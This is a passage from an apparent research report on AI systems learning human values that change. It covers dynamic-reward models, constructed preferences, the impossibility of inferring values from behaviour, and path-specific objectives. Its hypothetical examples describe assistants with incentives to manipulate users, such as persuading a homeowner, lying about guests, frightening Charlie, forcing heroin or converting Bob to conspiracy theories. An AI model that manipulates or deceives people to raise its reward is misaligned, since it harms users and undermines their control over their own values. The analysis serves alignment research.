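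In its simplest form, the weighted average is easy to apply to Bob. If converted Bob has weight w and sceptical Bob has weight 1 − w, the scores per step are

- for doing nothing: 10(1 − w) − 100w;
- for showing the theories: −100(1 − w) + 100w.

Showing the theories scores higher when w exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. But this assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. If converted Bob's numbers were ten times too large, the threshold would rise to about 85%. Sceptical Bob could also exaggerate his dislike to prevent his own conversion, and converted Bob could exaggerate in return. Carroll and colleagues note that this contest would never end.

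They think Pettigrew's approach makes significant progress, but ask where the weights would come from and warn that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. They add that Paul did not find the approach convincing. For an AI system, the weighted average gives a usable objective only after someone has chosen the weights and the scale.

### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

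A defender of the fixed value can deny that Alice's tastes change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this position in 1977. According to Carroll and colleagues, Stigler and Becker held that no one had explained any significant behaviour by assuming that tastes differ. Economists who follow them explain changes in behaviour by changes in people's income and in what they have built up over time. For example, someone who grows to love opera after years of listening may have had the same taste for musical pleasure all along and become better at getting it from opera.

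Robert Strotz showed in 1955 how a person with fixed preferences can appear to change their mind. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. A burger gives her comfort worth 10 on the day she eats it, and a salad gives her benefits worth 15 the next day. Tonight the burger is worth 10 to her and the salad 7.5, so she orders the burger. For a dinner 30 days away, the burger is worth 10/31, or about 0.32, and the salad 15/32, or about 0.47, so she plans to have the salad. When that evening comes, she orders a burger again, even though her rule for valuing things hasn't changed.

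This is a good reason not to infer a change of values from every change of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues cite an interpretation in which Stigler and Becker claim only that assuming stable tastes makes explanations simpler, not that tastes really are stable. The simpler explanation may be good enough for economics, but an assistant also has to know what to do. Alice's rule leads her to ask for salads a month ahead and burgers on the night, and the rule doesn't determine which request the assistant should follow. And if the assistant's soothing counts as just another change in her circumstances, a designer needs some further reason to forbid it.

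### Putting the person, or the whole history, into the state

To formalize this idea, the designer can treat Alice's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, like the weather. Alice then has one reward function instead of several, and it takes her cognitive state and the rest of the world as inputs. This function stays the same as her worry comes and goes.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the designer still has to decide how this function should use θ. If it scores each moment by Alice's cognitive state at that moment, which is the obvious choice, the agent can get more reward by moving her into a state that gives higher scores. The agent cannot change its reward function, but it may have a control incentive over Alice. If the designer chooses differently, they have to justify that choice, which is the problem they started with.

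A more general version puts the whole history into the state. Let ξ be a complete history, consisting of every state of the world, cognitive state and action from beginning to end, and let U(ξ) be any rule that gives each history a score. Carroll and colleagues prove that for every such rule there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same optimal policies. They construct it as follows:

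1. Replace each state with a record of everything that has happened so far, including the person's cognitive states.
2. After each action, add the action and its results to the record.
3. Give a reward of 0 at every step except the last.
4. At the last step, give a reward of U(ξ), which the agent can now compute because the record is complete.

The rewards along any history add up to U(ξ), so every policy has the same expected score in both models. A changing-reward problem can therefore always be rewritten as a fixed-reward problem. Some rules need only a shorter record. For example, if each moment is scored by the person's values at that moment, the state only needs to include the present θ.

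The theorem doesn't help the designer choose U. Suppose that Bob starts as a sceptic and the system acts three times. A designer might use any of these rules:

| What the system does | Sceptical Bob scores every step | Converted Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as he is at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing three times | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows the theories three times | −300 | 300 | 100 |

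By the theorem, each of these columns can serve as a single fixed reward function. The system leaves Bob alone under the first and converts him under the other two. The same construction would work for a rule that counted Bob's sneezes. So a fixed function always exists mathematically, but that is no reason to think it is Bob's value.

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that no general formula can derive the right rule from the model alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Diana's case has the same four scores and the same transitions as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to protect sceptical Bob and to side with energised Diana. A formula that uses only the structure of the model has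 to treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

The model leaves out facts that could matter, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on such omissions. A designer could add these facts to tell the cases apart, but would first have to know which facts make an influence acceptable. For a general assistant, the designer would have to know this for every hobby, political party and holiday destination that might come up.

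### Values that people make when asked

Research on constructed preferences casts doubt on whether Alice has a definite value even on a single day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review this research and apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat assistants on people's ratings. By their account, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than carrying complete rankings in their heads.

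Some of the evidence goes back to 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose option A over option B but give B the higher number when they rate the two on a numerical scale. A designer who learns from their choices will conclude that A has the higher reward, and one who learns from their ratings will conclude that B does. If choices and ratings both measure the same hidden value, at least one of them is faulty, and the designer needs a reason to trust the other.

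Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from what public opinion researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers given by people who have no opinion but want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. They looked for both in two sets of ratings used in AI training research. In one set, a person rated the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the assistant offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This person presumably didn't care how a chatbot says hello. In the other set, a person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a nearly identical request in different technical wording.

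These are extreme cases. When people rated two prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the pairs of ratings differed by at most 15 points out of 100, and 17% differed by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences and 4 to mistakes with the task, and judged only one to be a genuine attitude that was still forming. They selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general. They also count a response as a non-attitude when the content, such as a greeting, gives people nothing to have a preference about, so those 25 cases are weak evidence about whether Alice has a settled value for her health.

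Their results on harm are more troubling for designers who hope that errors will cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Carelessness could explain some of this, because a careless rating of a prompt that deserves nearly 100 will almost always be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

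They still expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and they accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. Stable preferences are most doubtful on sensitive and unfamiliar questions, which is also where designers most want guidance.

### Underdefined and therefore manipulable

Armstrong, who helped define uninfluenceable learning, also holds that human values are underdefined. The blog post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes an American survey from around 1950. When the question about communist journalists came first, 36% of respondents agreed that they should be free to report from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90% supported the American journalists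 and 73% supported the communist ones.

If the two groups of respondents were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist journalists differently depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong says the "true" values of these people were underdetermined. The survey measured opinions on a policy, which are not quite the same as values, and Armstrong admits in another post to sliding between "preferences", "values", "morals", "rewards" and "utilities". Still, a designer who wants to know what these people would reward has no obvious reason to prefer one order to the other.

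Armstrong expects people's values to be even less determined on questions that have not yet come up. Hardly anyone now cares whether Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus of France failed in their feudal duties to each other, just as their contemporaries did not worry about reforming medical liability law. The positions people take on future questions when they meet them will depend partly on accidents. The same post describes the resulting dilemma under the heading "Contingent means manipulable". If accidental facts settle people's values, a powerful enough agent can control the values by controlling the facts. If nothing settles them, an agent trying to serve them has no definite target. A designer can stop the agent from steering the result by fixing the order of the questions in advance, as with the child who could ask either parent about a career, but the value the agent learns is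 then partly the designer's choice.

Asking people about their preferences may also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* treats any attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention in how they form. It reports that making a choice is most likely to change a person's later preferences when their original ones were weak or uncertain. An agent that questions Alice closely to learn her value could therefore create a value she didn't have before.

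Some of the psychology supports a fixed value, however. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values such as security and benevolence, which are fairly persistent. A defender could say that Alice's fixed value lies in these abstract values and that she makes up only her taste in dinners on the spot. But abstract values guide choices without determining them. A reward function has to specify how many burgers are worth a given risk to Alice's heart, and she can value security and pleasure all her life without there being any fact about that number.

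Numbers may also be the wrong way to represent values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" meaning of human values. For example, if Alice ranks salad above burgers, the ranking does not record whether she sees eating well as a duty to her children or a matter of vanity. These motives would give an assistant different reasons to remind her to eat well, and perhaps different reasons to stop reminding her.

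### What an idealised person would want

A defender of a fixed value can accept that people make up answers under poor conditions and still hold that they have a definite value, which is what they would want under ideal conditions. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, the judge is an ideal observer who knows everything, can imagine everything vividly, and is impartial, calm and otherwise normal. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for AI. It is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to a single person.

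This is the best reply to the evidence on question order and framing. Someone who had thought about both groups of journalists together would presumably not give an answer that depended on the order of the questions. The survey suggests they might favour equal access, since many respondents who had first demanded access for American journalists seem to have felt bound to offer the same to communist ones. An agent that aimed at this idealised answer could treat the actual answers as evidence, as a direct learner does, and nothing it did to the respondents would change the target.

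Carroll and colleagues object that no one can reach these ideal conditions. Firth's observer would have to be omniscient, so no assistant will ever collect feedback from one. That makes the value hard to learn, but it doesn't show that the value doesn't exist, since a direct learner never observes its target anyway.

The more serious problem is that idealisation may not lead to a single answer. A fair-minded respondent would be equally consistent letting in both groups of journalists or keeping out both. Their choice might depend on what they learned first or who was arguing with them, as the actual answers did. Firth's observer avoids the problem of order by knowing everything at once, but it is unclear what such a being has in common with the person who filled in the survey. Yudkowsky's version stays closer to that person by referring to who they wish they were, but someone would have to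 elicit that wish, and the answer might depend on how they asked.

In the dynamic-reward model, choosing an ideal observer means choosing one θ, possibly an unreachable one, and scoring every history by it. The theorem about histories permits this choice, as it permits any other, but the ideal-observer theorist defends it on the grounds that better-informed and calmer judgements deserve more trust. This gives plausible results for Bob if conversion leaves him misinformed. It helps less with Alice, who was worried when she asked for salads and calm when she asked for burgers.

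### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

Even if Alice has a definite value that nothing can change, an AI system would still have to infer it from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behaviour alone is not enough to determine it.

The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* introduces the problem with a simple machine. The machine starts by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons, and it switches to the other one each time an outsider presses a third button, X. It may value pressing the first button, in which case X makes it malfunction. It may value pressing the second, in which case X corrects it. Or it may value following the outsider's signals. Anyone who reads the program can predict everything the machine will do, but the program doesn't determine which of these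 interpretations is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy they actually follow. Suppose that Alice orders salad when worried and a burger when soothed. All of these pairs fit:

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean |
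|---|---|---|
| Salad +1, burger −1 | Picks the best meal when worried, the worst when soothed | She values health, and being soothed clouds her judgement |
| Burger +1, salad −1 | Picks the worst meal when worried, the best when soothed | She values comfort, and worry clouds her judgement |
| +1 for what she actually orders, 0 otherwise | Always picks the best meal | She is perfectly rational |
| −1 for what she actually orders, 0 otherwise | Always picks the worst meal | She is perfectly self-defeating |
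| 0 for everything | Orders as Alice does, whatever the reward function | She values nothing |

The health pair and the comfort pair predict the same order every time, but they have opposite implications for the assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating a person when it pushes them towards situations in which they act very badly by their own reward function. Soothing Alice is manipulation if she values health, but it helps her stop making a mistake if she values comfort.

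The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Watching Alice for longer does not help, since the theorem holds even if the system knows what she would do in every state. Asking her doesn't help either, because her saying "I care about my health" is more behaviour, and the system can learn from it only by assuming something about her honesty and self-knowledge.

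A cautious system cannot avoid the risk by hedging. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best available policy. If a policy has a reward of v under some reward function, it has a reward of −v under the opposite function. Its regrets under the two functions are therefore the maximum minus v and v minus the minimum, where the maximum and minimum are the highest and lowest rewards any policy can get under the original function. These regrets add up to the range between the maximum and minimum, so at least one is half that range or more. If the assistant must pick one meal for Alice, salad has a regret of 0 if she values health and 2 if she values comfort. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way.

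When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they show that the principle fails here:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover Alice's policy by running the planner on the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
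2. A programmer can build the last three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so these absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible.
3. Turning the health pair into the comfort pair takes only a change of sign in both the planner and the reward function, so the two are about equally simple.

These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair, but they would already need to know which pair is correct.

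Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a shopper, for instance, has to include how much irrelevant numbers sway them. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

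### The assumptions that people already use

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", since designers could give a machine similar assumptions and let it learn the rest from data. The Boltzmann model that direct learners often use is one such assumption, but it is a poor one for people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

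For Alice, assuming that people judge better when calm favours the comfort pair, while assuming that they judge better when they keep their health risks in mind favours the health pair. Both assumptions are reasonable, and more records of her dinners would not help to choose between them, so a designer who picks one in effect picks her value.

This matters less when an assistant only has to choose as its user would. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found in an experiment that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing prompts. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt did. The impossibility theorem is compatible with this result, because all five pairs in Alice's table predict her choices perfectly. The pairs imply different actions when the assistant can affect whether she is worried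 or soothed, which is the situation that the designs in this report are meant for. Ellis and Huang also found that people often picked the less accurate way of communicating, so letting users decide how to express their values may not help much.

Armstrong has proposed building a value instead of looking for one. A podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute describes the research agenda as identifying people's "partial preferences" and combining them, using assumptions that designers supply, into an "adequate" utility function. Calling the function "adequate" implies that there is no true one to discover. A direct learner could still treat the result as its hidden fact if the preferences and the method of combining them are settled before the agent can influence either. The designers would then have to defend the method itself, since they could no longer say that it uncovers what Alice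 wanted all along.

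## Whether designs made for a reward program carry over to a person

Even if the designers have settled which reward function to treat as Alice's, the guarantees may not apply to her. Everitt and colleagues derived them for a reward function that is private, uninformative and state-based, typically a program running on a nearby computer. Alice's preferences are in her head, so the designers have to check each of these assumptions again for her.

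### People act on what they want

The number on a parameter tile can be private because it affects the world only through the agent's choice of action. Alice's preferences also guide her own shopping, cooking and phone calls to friends, whether or not she has an assistant. This adds an arrow to the diagram from her preferences to the next state of the world.

The new arrow completes a path from the assistant's action to its reward. The action changes Alice's later preferences, which change what she does, which changes the later state of the world, and her present preferences determine the reward for that state. Scoring by present preferences holds only the last step of this path fixed. If a changed Alice would do things that the present Alice likes, the assistant can get more reward by changing her.

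For example, suppose a house has eight untidy rooms. Its owner never does housework and currently gives one point for each room that ends up tidy, no matter who tidied it. An assistant has two days. It can tidy three rooms a day, for a total of six, or spend the first day persuading the owner to love housework, after which the owner tidies all eight on the second. Under the owner's current preferences, persuasion scores 8 and tidying scores 6, so a current-reward-function agent chooses persuasion.

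The agent would earn the same 8 points if the owner tidied the rooms in a bad mood, so it does not do this to make the owner easier to please. Making the agent TI-ignoring does not help either. It would then plan as if its own later actions will serve the present reward function, but it would still correctly predict that the owner will act on the new preferences.

Designs that take their reward function from somewhere else have the same problem. Suppose the owner's hidden true value gives one point per tidy room, and the owner would have wanted the same without the assistant. The scores are then as follows.

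| Design | What the assistant cannot change | Tidying | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The function that scores the rooms, as it is today | 6 | 8 |
| Direct learning | The hidden function that scores the rooms | 6 | 8 |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function the owner would have had without the assistant | 6 | 8 |
| Path-specific objective | The owner's preferences, including their effect on what the owner does | 6 | 0 |

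A defender might object that the example ignores the fact that people who never do housework usually dislike it. If the reward function subtracts c points for each room the owner tidies, persuasion scores 8 × (1 − c), which is less than 6 when c is more than a quarter. A reward function that included a dislike this strong would therefore stop the assistant from persuading the owner. But the designers would have to estimate c correctly, and the assistant would still persuade an owner whose dislike was mild.

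Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, which they admit is implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This outcome scores 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, because he is anxious and still short of his target. A system that goes by his original preferences would make him anxious anyway, because 0 is better than −1.

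The same arrow can give an assistant a reason to keep preferences as they are. In another of their examples, based on the cooking game Overcooked, the human player cares about the score and about delivering finished soups, but not about putting onions in pots. Doing a task makes the player like it more, and after one onion the player likes both tasks equally. The player would then spend more time on onions, which is worth less under the original preferences. An assistant that scores by those preferences therefore has a reason to stop the player from putting the first onion in a pot. TI-considering agents protect their reward function because their own later actions depend on it, but here the player's later actions are enough to create the incentive.

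### Holding the person's behaviour fixed too

A path-specific objective avoids the problem because it also leaves out what the owner does as a result of the new preferences. It counts the rooms that would be tidy if the assistant spent the first day talking and the owner went on disliking housework. No rooms would be tidy, so persuasion scores 0. Even if the assistant went back to work on the second day, the plan would score only 3.

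Farquhar and colleagues class current-reward-function optimisation as a fixed-state version of the path-specific objective. This comparison holds only for a private reward function, which does nothing in the model except score states. A person's preferences also produce behaviour, so fixing how states are scored is only part of what a path-specific objective does.

Carroll and colleagues overlook this difference when they list path-specific objectives as similar to scoring by the preferences a person would have had without the AI. In Charlie's case, they find that scoring by those preferences still favours frightening him. A path-specific objective would also assume that he kept aiming for two units and drinking one, so making him anxious would not raise the system's score.

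The method requires designers to decide which parts of a person to hold fixed. A program's reward parameters are in a known place, but a person's preferences are mixed up with beliefs, moods and habits. Suppose the designers of the housework assistant hold the owner's preferences fixed but not their beliefs. The assistant can then falsely tell the owner that guests are coming tomorrow. The owner still dislikes housework but tidies all eight rooms, so the assistant scores 8 by lying.

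The designers could also hold beliefs fixed. The lie would then score 0, but so would telling the owner about real guests, because the assistant would get no credit for anything the owner did with the news. *Constructive Alignment* keeps beliefs and preferences as separate variables in its model of a person, which lets designers treat them differently, but they would still need a rule that distinguishes informing someone from deceiving them.

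Hunger is just as hard to handle. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants an assistant to serve it, and say it is debatable whether this is a change in the person's reward function. If designers treat hunger as a preference and hold it at its level before breakfast, a second breakfast scores as well as the first, and the assistant will buy food for both. If they treat it as part of the state of the world, the assistant may try to make people hungry so that they enjoy their food more. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to divide the real world into variables, and that choosing which ones to treat as delicate is an ethical decision.

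### Preferences carry information

Under the uninformative assumption, knowing the reward functions so far does not help predict the next state for anyone who already knows the present state and the agent's action. A person who acts on their preferences will almost always violate this assumption, because knowing what they want helps predict what they will do. The assumption therefore usually fails along with the private one.

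It would also fail for someone who never acted on their preferences, because people change what they want when they learn something. An owner who suddenly wants the windows shut may have heard a storm warning. Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-considering agent may then have an incentive to change the reward function just to see how the user reacts. With a person, this could mean provoking them to find out what they know.

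This failure does less damage than the loss of privacy, because the guarantee for TI-ignoring agents needs only the other two assumptions.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

The reward in a current-reward-function agent's formula, R(S_t; Θ_k), does not include any preference about what the later reward function should be. The state-based assumption is that no such preference is needed.

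People often have such opinions. A smoker may wish to stop wanting cigarettes, and a new parent may dread becoming someone who cares only about work. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, she was judging how much her later wishes should count. In *Constructive Alignment*, preferences about which motives should guide one's actions belong to the layer called identity.

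These opinions add a shorter path to the diagram, from the assistant's action to the person's later preferences and then directly to their present score. This path can affect the score even if nobody tidies a room. Suppose the owner of the untidy house would hate to come to love housework and subtracts 3 points for that change. Persuasion then scores 5, so the assistant tidies instead. But the assistant also has a reason to protect the owner's dislike of housework, for instance by keeping away a friend who finds cleaning relaxing.

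A different owner may be ashamed of the mess and long to enjoy housework. If this owner adds 3 points for the change, persuasion scores 11 and is also what the owner wants. The two owners need different treatment, but persuasion scores 0 for both under a path-specific objective, which is calculated as if their preferences stayed at the baseline. This protects the first owner, though the owner's objection does not affect the score, and gives the assistant no reason to help the second.

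Breaking the state-based assumption is therefore not always bad for the person. An assistant that takes account of what people want to become must have some incentive to influence their preferences, and the guarantee was meant to exclude all such incentives.

In a dynamic-reward model, a person can object to being changed only by giving low scores to the actions that would change them. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another, which would make the objection explicit.

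*Constructive Alignment* instead treats preferences about influence as limits on what a system may do, separate from the reward it tries to increase. One limit is on how much conflict the system may cause between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments. Another is on how dissatisfied the person would be, looking back at the end. A policy that exceeds either limit is ruled out, however much reward it brings.

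The second of these limits would not stop the housework assistant, because it uses the owner's preferences at the end, when the owner loves housework and is glad to have been persuaded. *Constructive Alignment* also calls for bounds on manipulation, and those bounds would have to protect an owner who objects beforehand.

### Asking a person is different from running a program

A current-reward-function agent needs query access to its reward function. An ordinary program provides this easily because it always returns the same number for the same input, and running it repeatedly does not alter it.

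A person can answer only a few questions, and the wording can affect the answers. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. Some researchers model these effects with mathematics from quantum physics, where a measurement can change what it measures and the order of measurements can affect the results. In such a model, a person's preference has no definite value until the person is asked about it.

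This weakens the main argument for using the present reward function, that the function is already in place when the agent chooses. If the agent has to ask the owner how good each future would be, it must act, by asking, before it has the function. The owner could score the same plan differently when asked "Would you like to clean eight rooms?" than when asked "Would you like to spend a day making your home beautiful?" If the agent chooses the wording, it helps shape the function before the design's protection begins.

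RLHF relies on a model of how people's preferences arise from rewards, and people may not fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that deliberately try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model better. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two other groups. They steered one group towards comparing paths by the total reward along each, and the other towards comparing them by how far each fell short of the best available choices. In one experiment they trained people to answer in the intended way, and in another they replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one designed to bring out the intended kind of answer.

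The researchers knew the task's true reward function, so their aim was to get better evidence about it. That aim is harder to justify when the question is how Alice wants to live. Nobody has a separate record of her reward function, so nobody can check whether training made her answers more accurate or changed her preferences.

Designers can avoid asking the person questions while the agent runs by using a frozen model of the person's preferences. The file that holds the model can be private, uninformative and state-based. The guarantee that the agent has no reason to tamper then applies, but only to this file.

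The owner still has preferences and acts on them, but for this agent those preferences are part of the state of the world, like the rooms. If the file gives one point per tidy room, the housework assistant will leave the file alone and persuade the owner.

### How far the defenders' claims go

Everitt and colleagues state each assumption, say that it would be easy to miss without a causal diagram, and accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts. They recommend judging case by case how badly an assumption fails and what follows from the failure.

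The risk that a system will change what its user wants is small for a recommender with a frozen preference model, because the score doesn't depend on what the user does after changing. The risk is greater for an assistant whose objective covers tidy rooms, finished work or money in the bank, because the assistant could change what people want so that they bring these about themselves.

Everitt and colleagues also leave specifying a good reward function to others. Since their analysis covers only a fixed, intended task, they could argue that the housework assistant does nothing wrong. If the task is to have as many tidy rooms as possible, eight tidy rooms are better than six, and the assistant has not tampered with the function that counts them. If the owner also cares about not being talked into loving housework, the designers specified the wrong task.

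This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it is little help to a designer who wants to protect people from influence and cannot write down which changes in a person are acceptable. Everitt and colleagues' own example of influence on people is social media algorithms that may influence users' emotions. The private assumption fails even there, because users' emotions also affect what they buy, what they say and how they vote.

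## What each design does when the person's values change

### Certainty about a preference that does not exist

Suppose Alice's assistant has to book her a holiday by the sea or in the mountains, and Alice has no settled preference. She says yes if the assistant asks whether she would like to relax by the sea, and also if it asks whether she would like some mountain air.

The assistant is a direct learner. It starts with even odds that Alice prefers the sea or the mountains, and it assumes that her answers are right 80% of the time, however it words the question. It happens to ask about the sea three times, and each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the sea by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The probability that she prefers the sea rises from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then about 98%. Three questions about mountain air would have made the assistant just as sure that she prefers the mountains.

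The assistant had no incentive to prefer either wording, because in its model the wording makes no difference. Its learning process also counts as uninfluenceable, because the definition depends on the agent's prior, and this assistant's prior includes no world in which wording matters. A design can therefore remove the incentive to manipulate Alice and still leave the assistant nearly certain of something false.

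That certainty affects what the assistant does. If the right holiday is worth 10, the wrong one −40 and waiting 0, the assistant books once its confidence exceeds 80%. After three answers, it expects booking the sea to be worth about 9.2, so it books. Alice may then grow fond of the sea because she went there, and her later answers will seem to confirm the guess. *Constructive Alignment* describes the general problem that if people construct their preferences while interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise.

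The designers could add a third hypothesis, that Alice is indifferent and answers at random. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, three answers for the sea still leave the assistant 79% sure that she prefers the sea and only 19% sure that she is indifferent. It would do better to vary the wording, because if it asked three questions of each kind and she agreed every time, the probability of indifference would rise to 66%. But indifference is itself a definite value, since it means she would be equally happy with either trip. If she has never thought about the question, she might be miserable on one of them.

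Modelling the wording effect can cause the opposite failure, in which the assistant avoids false certainty but learns nothing. Suppose the designers notice that people agree with whatever the question suggests, and they write a likelihood in which everyone does so regardless of their preference. Every answer is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even however many questions the assistant asks. If the designers had started it at 85% for the sea, it would book the sea whatever Alice answered, and their guess would take the place of her value.

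If the designers assume a weaker wording effect, the result falls in between. Suppose people who prefer the sea say yes to the sea question 95% of the time, and people who prefer the mountains do so 65% of the time. Three yeses then bring the assistant to 76% and a fourth to 82%, which is enough to book. So how soon it books depends on how strong the designers think the wording effect is. They can't use Alice's answers to check this, because she has no preference to compare them with.

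### Rewards that depend on what the system does

The holiday assistant goes wrong because it predicts Alice badly. Armstrong has argued that a learner can still have a reason to change people even if it predicts them perfectly and treats their value as a fixed fact.

Armstrong (2016) began the argument by claiming, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, that a cooperative inverse reinforcement learner could force its user to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. A commenter replied that such a learner treats the true function as a historical fact. In the commenter's example, a system assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and the system assumes that people report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin then has an expected value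 of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The system also calculates only a 44% chance that the person would say afterwards that they liked it. It therefore has no reason to give them any.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point more generally in the comments. A Bayesian system that doesn't recognise that it can affect what a person says won't try to, and one that does recognise this won't take the resulting words at face value. He could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulated people in the way Armstrong described, except by writing the update rule separately from the model or by letting the system's actions affect the preferences themselves.

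Armstrong's post *Heroin model* tries to construct one. The system can force heroin on a person or not, and the person then reacts in one of five ways, from strongly seeking more to strongly avoiding it. This person will strongly seek heroin if forced to take it and mildly avoid it otherwise. The system considers 25 possible utility functions, each pairing an attitude after being forced with an attitude after being left alone. In five of them the two attitudes are the same. The other 20 are conditional, such as "strongly wants heroin if forced to take it, otherwise mildly prefers to avoid it".

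The system prefers simple functions and starts with vague information that people think heroin is bad, so it is initially more than 90% sure that forcing heroin on the person would be wrong. Before it acts, it learns how people really react in both situations. Because it assumes that people act rationally on their utility functions, only the conditional function just described fits those reactions. That function gives 2 for forcing heroin on the person and 1 for leaving them alone, so the system forces it on them.

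The system never believes that it is changing the person's utility function. In its model, the person always had the conditional function, and forcing the drug on them satisfies it. If it instead modelled the drug as overwriting the original function, the person's behaviour after taking the drug would not be evidence of what they originally wanted. But the system can't learn from observation that the drug overwrites the function, because any behaviour looks rational under some conditional function. *Heroin model* points out that better predictions make this system behave worse.

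One commenter pointed out that the person never decides whether the system forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how they would rate the two situations against each other. A function that subtracts 1,000 from everything that happens after forcing predicts the same behaviour, but it gives −998 for forcing and 1 for leaving them alone, so the system would leave them alone. Armstrong replied that the strength of the person's craving could be evidence of high reward. The commenter asked why a craving couldn't equally show that going without the drug had become very bad, and Armstrong conceded the point. The model therefore shows only that the system's choice can depend on a comparison that behaviour cannot reveal, and that calling the function "fixed" doesn't settle the comparison. It doesn't show that such a system must drug anyone.

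Banning conditional functions would not work either. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, another of Armstrong's posts, uses hunger as an example. The simple function "less hunger is better" leads to the same choices as a conditional function that rewards eating when hungry and not eating when full. Similarly, most people would accept a function that rewards an operation if the patient consents and rewards leaving the patient alone otherwise, but a system that expected the operation to go well would still have a reason to talk the patient into consenting.

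Armstrong's post replied to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that the best policy in an assistance game cannot rig its learning. Shah answered that this claim holds only relative to the game's prior, and that a bad prior or update rule could still lead to bad behaviour. He also agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the problem of people learning new preferences. The two positions are compatible, because Shah is defending a theorem about agents whose model of the person is right, while Armstrong is asking where the right model would come from.

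### Bob over one step and over many

Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model can show what happens when the assumption of a fixed value is false. Bob scores a step of conspiracy theories at −100 and a step of nothing at 10 when he is a sceptic, but at 100 and −100 when he is a convert. Showing him the theories converts him by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back into a sceptic.

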